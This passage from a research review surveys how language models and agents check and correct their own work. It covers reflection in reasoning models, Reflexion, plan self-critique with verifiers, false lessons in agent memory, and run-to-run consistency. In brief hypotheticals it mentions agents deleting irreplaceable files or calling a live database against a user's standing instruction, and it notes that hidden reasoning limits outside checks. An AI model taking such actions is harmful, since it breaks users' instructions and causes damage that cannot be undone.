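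Later counts suggest that base models very rarely correct themselves successfully. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted transcripts in which a model went wrong, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Six models without reasoning training, most of them base models, each produced between 10 and 44 such transcripts in 4,800 attempts at maths problems, or less than 1%. Four reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because the count leaves out checks that failed or weren't needed, so a base model could often write "wait" but seldom benefit from it.

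Kim and colleagues also found signs that the habit is easy to bring out. They trained several models on just 800 transcripts rich in expressions of doubt, probably too few to teach much maths. Some models' scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose to as much as 2.6 times their previous level, while others fell sharply. The models that improved were those that already gave words like "Wait" a reasonable probability. So the dispute is partly about degree, because base models seem to have the beginnings of the habit, some more than others.

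Copying transcripts apparently worked here, although copying corrections had failed for Kumar and colleagues. But a higher score doesn't show that a model has learned to correct its answers. Researchers have to look at which answers it reached first to find that out.

### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 transcripts on five sets of maths problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning one that was complete or needed only trivial arithmetic to finish. People who checked 426 of these marks agreed with about 94% of them.

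Kang and colleagues defined reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning the model kept either a right answer or the same wrong one. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. Text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The first two columns of figures below are rounded averages over the five problem sets. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong.

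| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 19% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 17% |
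| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 14% |

Rechecking looks more useful in the last column than in the 2% figure because Kang and colleagues counted every restatement of an answer. A model that corrected itself once and then repeated the new answer nine times would have one corrective reflection out of ten. Rechecking removed 7% to 19% of errors, a modest but real benefit. No model lost accuracy on average, whereas prompted revision often made models worse. In terms of the revision formula, rechecking helped despite few recoveries because it did little harm.

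As models rechecked their first answers, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench but changed by between −1.2 and +2.1 points on the 2024 AIME exam. Models also often seem to recheck most on the problems where they need it least. Six of the eight models proposed more answers per problem on Math500 than on the harder AIME exam, with Magistral averaging 9.3 on Math500 and 3.9 on the AIME.

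Kang and colleagues cut this text short by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, or at its third if a small classifier predicted that the problem would benefit from more reflection. The model used 24.5% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%. That may be a good trade for a cheap service, but it means about a fifth more wrong answers.

Newer work finds the same stability outside maths. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers three sets of maths problems and two of multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. It reports that models proposed an answer about eight times per transcript, and that all the proposals in a transcript matched about 87% of the time.

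Once a reasoning model reaches an answer, it usually keeps that answer for the rest of the run. This does little to make separate runs agree. If the model first arrives at 12 in one run and 15 in another, it will probably use the remaining tokens in each run to confirm the number it already has.

### Longer transcripts, better first answers

Rechecking changes few answers, so it isn't obvious why models improve when they train on transcripts full of it. To investigate, Kang and colleagues collected transcripts in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting these transcripts after the first appearance of a candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest transcripts covered 6,754 problems and the one with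 the longest covered 3,405.

Among models trained on transcripts from Qwen3-8B, those that trained on the longest transcripts scored 4.05 points higher on average than those that trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for only 0.3, even though the models wrote an extra 5,636 tokens of reflection per problem. With transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15, so the split depends partly on which model wrote the transcripts.

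Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it solve new ones. But the models had little chance to learn to correct mistakes in this experiment, because the transcripts mostly contained a right answer followed by further support for it.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used about 6,000 problems for which they had both a transcript that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective transcripts in the training data from none to all. Llama's accuracy stayed between 25.6% and 27.3% and Qwen's between 43.1% and 44.8%, with no trend in either. The models also didn't become more likely to follow a wrong candidate answer with a right one. As in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, training on corrections didn't teach the models to correct their own mistakes.

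Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two models that Kang and colleagues tested before and after training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. Kumar and colleagues would predict this for training that doesn't specifically reward improvement between attempts.

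### Checks before the first answer

The main limit of *First Try Matters* is that it looks for corrections only after a model's first candidate answer. If a model makes an algebra mistake in its third line, notices it in the fifth and fixes it before giving the right answer, the study would record a correct first try and no correction. Some of the gain in first answers may therefore come from better checking along the way.

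*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in a transcript support or undermine one another, provides evidence that these earlier checks work. When a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps led to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), models also backtracked sooner when they succeeded. On problems from the 2024 AIME, they typically first backtracked after about 2,000 words in successful attempts and about 3,000 in failed ones. This doesn't show that backtracking sooner causes success, because a model may take longer to detect an error when a problem is hard for it.

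*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions, where a model either remembers the answer or doesn't, but raised it on arithmetic with altered rules. Models trained on a mixture of direct and backtracking transcripts were bad at choosing between the two styles, tending to rely on irrelevant features of the wording instead of the structure of the problem. Two versions of the same question could therefore get different amounts of checking.

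### Can richer reflection rescue failed checks?

Rechecking might be so ineffective because models do the wrong kind. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning into 17 kinds. After giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, QwQ, mostly repeated the same reasoning and rarely examined the cause of a mistake or reconsidered their approach. By rechecking, DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

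Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each transcript just after that answer and prompted the model to identify the cause of the mistake, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, with worked examples of each. The model reached the right answer in 43 cases, or 69.3%.

Such a high success rate suggests that the models could solve many of these problems but that their usual checks didn't use that ability. The experiment doesn't show how much the richer reflection contributed, because it didn't include a plain second attempt for comparison. If the models would have solved half of these problems on a fresh try, about 31 of the 43 successes would have happened without the special prompt.

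Chen and colleagues also tested the prompt only on answers they knew to be wrong, so their results don't show how often it would change right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 was right 87% of the time on their main set of AIME problems. Even if the richer prompt corrected 69.3% of its mistakes there, reviewing every answer would raise accuracy only if it changed fewer than about 10% of the right answers to wrong ones.

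They also found that steps restating or reorganising earlier results made up a larger share of successful transcripts than of failed ones, which bears directly on consistency within a run. In one failed transcript, the model listed two conditions for a letter to appear in the last word of a list, worked through the first and forgot the second. Restating both before answering might have prevented this. The finding is only a correlation, but it held for code as well as maths, and for MiniMax-M2, a newer model. MiniMax-M2's checks also seemed more useful, since they made up a larger share of its successful transcripts than of its failed ones.

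### Doubt without a visible error

Checks also differ in what prompts them. Kim and colleagues call a correction reactive if an error has already surfaced, for example as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive if it starts from doubt alone. A shop's agent corrects reactively if it calculates a refund of minus £20 and looks again, and proactively if it gets a plausible £20 and looks again anyway.

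Proactive corrections made up between 22% and 35% of the successful corrections in the four reasoning models. The other six models produced 16 proactive corrections in total. Kim and colleagues argue that proactive correction matters because a chain of thought can go wrong without any visible sign of error, so a model that rechecks only after a contradiction may never recheck.

On average, only 24.4% of the proactive signals of doubt came when the reasoning had gone wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for a small DeepSeek model. The models therefore doubted sound reasoning about three times as often as faulty reasoning, so doubting raises accuracy only if a model is more than three times as likely to repair a faulty chain as to abandon a sound one. Kim and colleagues counted corrections only in transcripts that ended with the right answer, so their results don't show how often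 doubt led a model to a wrong one.

To test how models perform without expressing uncertainty, researchers trained them on 800 of their own correct transcripts, written under an instruction to express none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 24 of 30 problems (80.0%) to 13 (43.3%). All five models got worse, though for the weakest this meant solving one or two problems instead of four or five. The training may also have taught the models to reason more briefly in general, so the loss of expressed doubt might not explain the whole drop.

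Kim and colleagues support their account with a mathematical argument. They measure a model's uncertainty about the answer as entropy, in which one bit corresponds to a toss-up between two answers and three bits to a choice among eight equally likely ones. They assume that each expression of doubt reduces the entropy by at least δ while it is above some level η, and that the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ at each step. The expected number of steps to reach η is then at most

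starting entropy ÷ (ρ × δ)

Starting at 3 bits with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, this would take at most 120 steps on average. Kim and colleagues subtract η from the starting entropy, which makes the limit too low, because the last doubt can take the entropy well below η. Their argument also assumes that no step raises the entropy, which is already most of the conclusion. The result doesn't show that the model ends up right, although the paper claims it does, because a model that is certain of a wrong answer also has an entropy of zero.

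An agent that doubts its answer and rechecks it can still keep a misconception, for example by counting a refund period again from the same wrong date. Kim and colleagues note that a tool's result can expose errors that stay hidden in the model's own reasoning.

### Reasoning that researchers can't read

All of this depends on transcripts, which may leave out part of what a model does. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On school maths problems, the models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in less than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on the same kind of problem. A count of written corrections would therefore miss most of the recoveries in the R1 models.

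Some experimental models reason without writing anything, and they can evidently still change course. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which multiple-choice answer such a model favoured at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Just over half of the switches were to the right answer.

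The larger obstacle is commercial, because developers of the leading closed models often show users only a summary of the chain of thought, or nothing. Chen and colleagues chose open models because they needed unaltered transcripts, and Kang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also studied models whose full reasoning they could read. Without the full transcript, nobody outside the companies can make the same counts, because a summary may leave out the first candidate answer, the repetitions and the abandoned steps. The developers could make these counts themselves and publish the results without releasing the transcripts.

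## Agents that revise plans and learn from failed attempts

An agent's errors add up over many steps. Suppose it gets 1% of its steps wrong at random and any wrong step ruins the task. It will then complete a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it reviews each step and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 82% of tasks. But if the review also spoils 0.5% of the good steps, the chance that a step ends up right is

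0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.99305

and the agent completes only about 50% of tasks. There are 99 good steps for every bad one, so a harm rate above about 0.8% would make this review worse than none. The two Llama models in Zhang's study spoiled 5.4% and 19.1% of their right answers. A reviewer that unreliable would almost never get through 100 steps, even if it repaired 80% of the errors.

Real tasks differ from this model in both directions. Many wrong steps, such as opening the wrong file, do no lasting damage, but others, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads an instruction may follow the misreading at every later step. But an agent's actions also produce external feedback, such as error messages, that can reveal a mistake.

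### Writing a lesson after each failure

Reflexion is a method that gives an agent several attempts at a task and has it write itself a note after each failure. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe it as a loop:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the scaffold records its actions and their results.
2. An evaluator, which may be a program or a language model, scores the attempt, often just as a pass or a fail.
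3. After a failure, a language model reads the record and the score, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The scaffold adds this lesson to a memory that usually holds the latest one to three lessons.
5. The agent starts the task again with the lessons in its text.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in the notes.

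In one example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated room. On its first attempt it found both objects on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote itself a note to look for the lamp before the mug, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and then switched on the lamp. The advice about the order made no difference, but the lamp's location was useful.

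### What told the agent that it had failed

These results come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they are now mostly of historical interest. But the signal of failure differed between tasks, which still matters for interpreting newer agents. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks the agent completed correctly.

| Task | Signal of failure | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
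| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text game | The game's report of success and a hand-written rule for stuck attempts | about 75 | 97 |
| HotpotQA, with the relevant text supplied | Comparison with the right answer | 68 | 80 |
| HumanEval, Python programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| MBPP, Python programs | Tests the model wrote itself | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| 50 hard HumanEval problems in Rust | Tests the model wrote itself | 60 | 68 |
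| 40 hard LeetCode problems | Tests the model wrote itself | 7.5 | 15.0 |

In ALFWorld, the scaffold stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. The comparison agent restarted under the same rule but wrote no lessons, and it stopped improving after six or seven attempts, so reflection added something beyond extra tries. But each retry was in the same room, so a note about where a lamp was would help only in that room.

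The HotpotQA experiment used an oracle label, so it had the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified. In that setting, Shinn and colleagues found that showing the model its previous attempt helped, and that adding a written lesson raised accuracy by a further 8 points.

Self-written tests fall between intrinsic self-correction and external feedback. The model chooses the inputs and expected outputs, but the actual outputs come from running the program. Such a test can reveal a coding mistake, but not a misreading of the task that the model repeated when it wrote the test.

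The loss on MBPP is explained by wrong programs that passed the model's own tests, which the agent submitted without further review. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. The tests also rejected many correct programs. Of the programs that failed, 59% were correct on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval.

On the 50 Rust problems, Shinn and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and lessons. With tests but no lessons it stayed at 60%, and with lessons but no tests it fell to 52%. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and introduced errors. The gain and the drop are each only four problems, but the pattern matches the experiments on single answers, where models lost accuracy by revising answers that were already right.

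The method also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent searches for a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful. The agent could learn that a purchase was wrong without learning which search would have found the right product.

### Planning with an exact checker

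Planning puzzles let researchers test a model's critique of its own work directly, because a program can check every plan. In Blocksworld, a robot hand has to rearrange blocks into a given set of stacks, moving one block at a time. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if nothing rests on it, and the block is then in the hand. A program called VAL follows a plan action by action and reports any broken precondition or unmet goal. Researchers call a checker like this a sound verifier. It needs only the rules and the goal, not an oracle label, so a real user could run it too.

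Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 40 when it had one attempt at each problem. It solved 55 when a second instance of GPT-4 criticised each plan and the first tried again, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 88 when VAL, a plan validator, replaced the GPT-4 critic.

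At the end of the self-critique runs, 45 plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of them (84%). The loop stopped whenever GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the invalid plans left at the end were bound to be ones it had approved by mistake, and the 84% can't be taken as the rate at which it approves invalid plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4's judgement on 500 Blocksworld plans and found that it approved 18.6% of the invalid ones and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones.

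They also tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, on colouring a graph so that connected points differ, and on Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, out of 100 problems for each puzzle. The two right-hand columns show results with a sound verifier. In the last column, GPT-4 received the original prompt each time, with no feedback.

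| Puzzle | One attempt | Own critique | Verifier names the first error | Verifier picks from 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The Blocksworld scores of 40% and 55% match those in the earlier paper, which has two of the same authors, so they probably come from the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

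A little arithmetic shows why self-critique helped in one puzzle and hurt in another. Let *p* be the share of proposed answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers the critic approves, and *f* the share of wrong answers it approves. Then

share of approved answers that are right = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For Blocksworld, the formula gives 75%, compared with 40% for a single plan. The actual loop reached only 55%, perhaps because GPT-4 kept proposing invalid plans for the hardest problems and each new plan gave the critic another chance to approve one by mistake. In graph colouring, GPT-4 approved 4.2% of the right answers and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was useless as evidence. The formula gives 11%, lower than the 16% for a single attempt. GPT-4 would usually reject even a right colouring and ask for another.

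A sound verifier can also make an agent's results more consistent without making its plans more alike. If one guess in five is valid, 15 independent guesses will include a valid one 96% of the time. Almost every run would then succeed, though different runs might find different plans.

A precise error report can evidently help a model repair a plan. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback hardly matters as long as the verifier is sound, which fits their results on three puzzles but not on Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when told only that a plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error, compared with 68% from fresh attempts. Valmeekam and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 74% against 86% on 50 problems.

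### Why a later critique of plans did better

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains without a verifier to guide revisions. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3% by criticising and revising its own plans, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. With up to seven blocks, Gemini improved from 57.2% to 79.5%. VAL was used only to score the final plans.

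In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 received the rules, the problem and the plan, and could critique the plan in any way. Bohnet and colleagues instead told the model to take the actions in order, check each one's preconditions and write down the resulting state. These instructions replace one difficult judgement about the whole plan with a series of easy ones. Suppose a plan stacks block A on block B and then picks up B. Once the model has written that A is on B, it can detect that the next action breaks a rule.

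In some Blocksworld runs, the model also produced five critiques of each plan, and the software took a majority vote on whether the plan was right. If each critique is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right 94% of the time. Real critiques share some errors, but Gemini's results with voting came close to its results when VAL checked the plans.

Voting on the plans themselves works less well because a planning problem, like a SAT problem, can have several valid answers, which can split the vote. A vote on whether a particular plan is valid has only two possible results. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the most common of 15 Blocksworld plans, it solved 42% of the problems, barely more than with a single plan.

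Other differences between the experiments make it hard to credit the critique alone. Bohnet and colleagues used newer models, wrote the problems in a formal planning language instead of English, and generally included many worked examples in the first prompt, while the earlier study included one. The model's ability clearly mattered. With a similar method, the smaller Gemma-2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld and improved only modestly on Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. On a harder version of Logistics with up to eight packages, self-critique raised the score from 18.9% to only 32.8%, because recognising that a plan is invalid helps little if the model can't find a valid one.

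The apparently conflicting results are therefore compatible. Models can sometimes check a plan well if the rules are explicit and the model is good enough to apply them one action at a time. The rules are explicit in Blocksworld but only partly so in holiday planning, where the traveller may not have stated every requirement. None of these studies tested a reasoning model, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current systems plan.

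### Learning across a long series of experiments

The early tests of Reflexion mostly used short tasks that an agent either passed or failed. Tan, Tsang and Qian tested reflection on a longer task with graded results in *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. An agent searched for new stable materials in 30 chemical systems, each a set of elements it could combine. It worked through eight episodes per system and could carry written lessons from one episode to the next.

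Reflection increased the number of new stable materials found per episode by 4.6 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and by 6.5 for the larger Qwen3.5-122B. The agents also improved from episode to episode, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that memory, not luck, caused the gains. Steady improvement does make luck less likely, but it is weaker evidence that the written lessons caused the gains, because a plain record of earlier results might also help an agent choose its next experiment.

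The lessons led the agents to concentrate on families of compounds that were already close to being stable and to cover fewer combinations of elements. This is sensible when good materials cluster together, but when good materials are rare and scattered, an agent may settle too soon on a mediocre family. Tan and colleagues raise this risk but do not test it directly.

Reflection could also make separate agents less alike, as can happen when they repair a circular preference in different ways. If two copies of an agent happen to find different promising families in the first episode, each may write a lesson that keeps it searching within the family it found.

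An agent may also write a good lesson and then not follow it, a recurring failure that Tan and colleagues call "actor non-compliance". This is a form of inconsistency within a run, and more reflection may not fix it, since the agent already has the advice in its text.

### Changing what the agent reads

An agent can ignore its own earlier findings even within a single attempt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues call this "behavioural state decay" in *Remember When It Matters* (2026). The agent may read a requirement early and violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or repeat a command that has already failed. The relevant information may still be in its context but no longer affects what it does.

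Wu and colleagues added a memory agent that keeps a list of requirements, facts and failed attempts. At regular intervals, it either sends the working agent a short reminder or sends nothing. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

| Working agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | τ²-Bench |
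|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% to 45.9% | 55.0% to 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up 2.4 points | up 2.5 points |

Sonnet's larger gain may partly reflect help from a stronger model. The Opus result is closer to self-correction, because the same model did the work and wrote the reminders, and its gain was small. Sending reminders selectively also worked better than sending one every time or showing the agent the whole list. For example, a reminder about a £400 limit is useful just before the agent books a flight, but constant reminders could distract it from the rest of the trip.

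LoongReflect takes the opposite approach and removes text that might mislead the agent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LOONGREFLECT*, trained agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia to use two special actions:

- To reflect, the agent summarises the evidence it has verified, states what is missing or doubtful, and decides whether to continue.
- To backtrack, it returns to an earlier point that it considers reliable. The scaffold removes the later steps from the agent's text and leaves a short note on what went wrong.

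Suppose an agent is looking for a director's birthplace and has spent six steps reading about a different person with the same name. If an ordinary agent notices the mistake, those six steps stay in its context, and details from them might end up in the final answer. An agent that backtracks sees only the steps before the mistake and a warning about the namesake.

Two sources of feedback shaped this behaviour in training. The first was a copy of the model that received hints based on the full record of the attempt, including abandoned branches and the outcome but not the answer itself. The trained model learned to imitate this copy only when reflecting or backtracking. The second was reinforcement learning, which rewarded attempts that ended in the right answer.

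The two kinds of training can change the model's weights in conflicting ways. For example, the proposed change from the better-informed copy might be (3, −2) and the one from the reward (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2, and the negative sign means that the changes conflict. The method removes the conflicting part of the first change, leaving (3, 0), and then combines the two. This favours reflection that improves the outcome over reflection that only resembles the copy's.

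Zhang and colleagues tested two small Qwen2.5 models on seven sets of questions. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With their method, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.2, compared with 33.6 for the best competing method, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.2, compared with 36.6.

Removing parts of the method from the smaller model lowered its average:

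| Version of the smaller model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 46.2 |
| No adjustment for conflicting changes | 41.2 |
| No training from the better-informed copy | 40.5 |
| No reward for right answers | 39.1 |
| No backtracking | 33.1 |
| No reflection | 30.8 |

Reflection and backtracking seem essential to this agent, but the table probably overstates how much they would help another one. Without reflection, the agent scored below the best competing method, so the rest of its design may have depended on reflection. Results also varied across the seven sets. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on three of them, and removing the better-informed copy raised the smaller model's score on one set from 55.4 to 63.3.

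The training relied heavily on the answer key. To create the first examples, the researchers had a larger model answer questions. Whenever it was about to give a wrong answer, the software replaced the answer with a reflection and let the model continue. Once trained, the agent had to decide for itself when to reflect, although it could still search for more evidence. On maths problems, where searching didn't help, it scored only 1.2 and 1.8 points higher than the competing search agent.

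### How a false lesson makes an agent consistently wrong

A mistake in an agent's memory can affect every later run, whereas one in its chain of thought normally disappears when the run ends. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an agent that wrongly concludes that an online service always returns errors with a particular setting. The agent stops using that setting, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. Du calls this self-reinforcing error.

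Suppose the service fails at random on 20% of calls, and an agent writes "avoid this service" after its first failure. The chance that it is still using the service after ten calls is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 89 out of 100 such agents will have given up on a service that works four times out of five. Each of those agents now makes the same choice every time, so measured agreement between runs would rise.

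An agent that wrongly believes the service is reliable keeps calling it and sees it fail, so this mistake is easier to correct than the opposite one. False lessons to avoid something are therefore likely to last longer than false lessons to try something.

Repeated summarising can also make an agent's memory unreliable. Du gives the example of a user who tells an agent on the first day never to call the live database directly. If the scaffold keeps condensing the history, this instruction may disappear by the third summary, and the agent may then call the database even though nothing in its memory is false.

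*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reflection that relies on the model's own knowledge from reflection anchored in results from the environment. They present the second as a way to reduce invented claims and cite research in which letting memory grow without limits made agents worse because errors spread through it. But an agent can still learn a false lesson from real results, as the agent that gave up on the service did when it drew too strong a conclusion from a real failure.

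As a partial remedy, Du discusses requiring each lesson to cite specific recorded events. An agent might need to cite three failures before calling a service unreliable. In the example, this cuts the share of agents that give up within ten calls from 89% to 32%. But the service still fails occasionally, so 96% of the agents will have collected three failures within 30 calls. The rule mostly delays the false lesson, because it counts failures and ignores successes. An agent would do better to record both and compare the service's success rate with that of the alternatives.

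Citations also help when the lesson is wrong, because a person reviewing the agent's memory can follow them back to the events and see that three failures out of 15 calls don't justify the word "always".

### Checking facts before they enter memory

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose checking each fact before the agent stores it. Suppose a conversation gives Alice's graduation year as 2012, but the model extracts 2015. The gate prompts the model, five times by default, to rate from 0 to 1 how well the original text supports the extracted fact. The agent stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7. Ratings of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.4 average 0.2, so the gate would reject 2015.

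The usual ways of managing memory wouldn't catch this mistake, because they keep facts that seem relevant, new or useful, and the wrong year is just as relevant and new as the right one.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on candidate facts, half of which were false, so a memory that accepted everything would be 50% false. Two of their test sets were based on conversations from existing collections, with errors added, and the third was synthetic.

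| Test set | False facts in memory with the gate | True facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam, long conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC-Contam, shorter conversations | 36.7% | 93% |
| MemContam, synthetic texts | 1.2% | 100% |

The first set contained 50 true facts and 50 false ones. Based on the percentages, the gate blocked about 35 of the false facts and about 21 of the true ones. On the second set, which had 41 of each, it blocked about 19 false facts and 3 true ones. Zhang and Li treat the synthetic result as an upper limit because those texts were short, clear, and written by a related model.

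The realistic tests were also easier than real use in one respect. The experimenters put the true versions of the planted facts into the agent's memory before the gate checked the planted ones against it. The gate therefore had to detect that a false statement contradicted a true one already stored. In practice, the false version might arrive first. A gate that compares new facts with old ones could then reject the truth because it contradicts the error, which would make memory more consistent but not more accurate.

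Asking the model five times reduces random variation in its judgement but does less to correct a misunderstanding it repeats each time. The five checks took about a third of a second per fact, and a version with one yes-or-no question took less than a tenth of that time.

The gate is better suited to facts copied from a text than to lessons drawn from experience. It would probably accept a note that the service failed on Tuesday, since the record supports that note, but the agent could still overgeneralize when it turns several such notes into a rule.

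An agent needs new evidence to overturn a false rule, so Du also suggests letting memories expire. An agent that drops its lesson after 50 tasks will call the service again and will probably find that it works. Expiry suits lessons that can be relearned with little harm, since the worst result is another failed call. A lesson about never deleting the live database should stay in memory until a person removes it.

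## Whether repeated runs of the same task agree

Most of the experiments so far scored a single run of each task, or compared a first answer with its revision. To find out whether an agent's runs agree, researchers have to give it the same task many times. The results of these repeated runs are also relevant to a wider dispute about whether systems become more consistent as they become more intelligent.

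### The hot mess hypothesis

Omohundro expected intelligent systems to make themselves more rational, but AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess hypothesis, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He reasoned that intelligent systems are also complex, which makes it harder for everything they do to serve a single goal.

His evidence was a survey of 15 people, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Four listed a total of 60 AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This is weak evidence because it records a few people's impressions. The question about coherence also mixed two ideas: how well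 a single goal explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity undermines itself.

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these impressions with measurements of how much of a model's error changes from run to run.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Suppose the right refund is £20. A steady agent pays £25 on every run, while an erratic agent pays £15 on half of its runs and £25 on the other half. Both are always £5 out, so both have an average squared error of 25. The steady agent's error is all bias, which is the gap between an agent's average answer and the right one. The erratic agent's average is exactly right, so its error is all variance, which is the spread of its answers around their own average. In general,

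error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. An agent that makes the same errors on every run scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

The same method works for a question with two options, A and B, where A is right. The pair (1, 0) represents the right answer, and *q* is the share of runs on which a model picks A.

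- When the model picks B, its answer is (0, 1), which is wrong by 1 in both places and has a squared error of 2. This happens on a share 1 − *q* of runs, so the average error is 2(1 − *q*).
- The model's average answer is (*q*, 1 − *q*), which is wrong by 1 − *q* in both places. Bias² is therefore 2(1 − *q*)².
- Variance is the rest of the error, which comes to 2*q*(1 − *q*).

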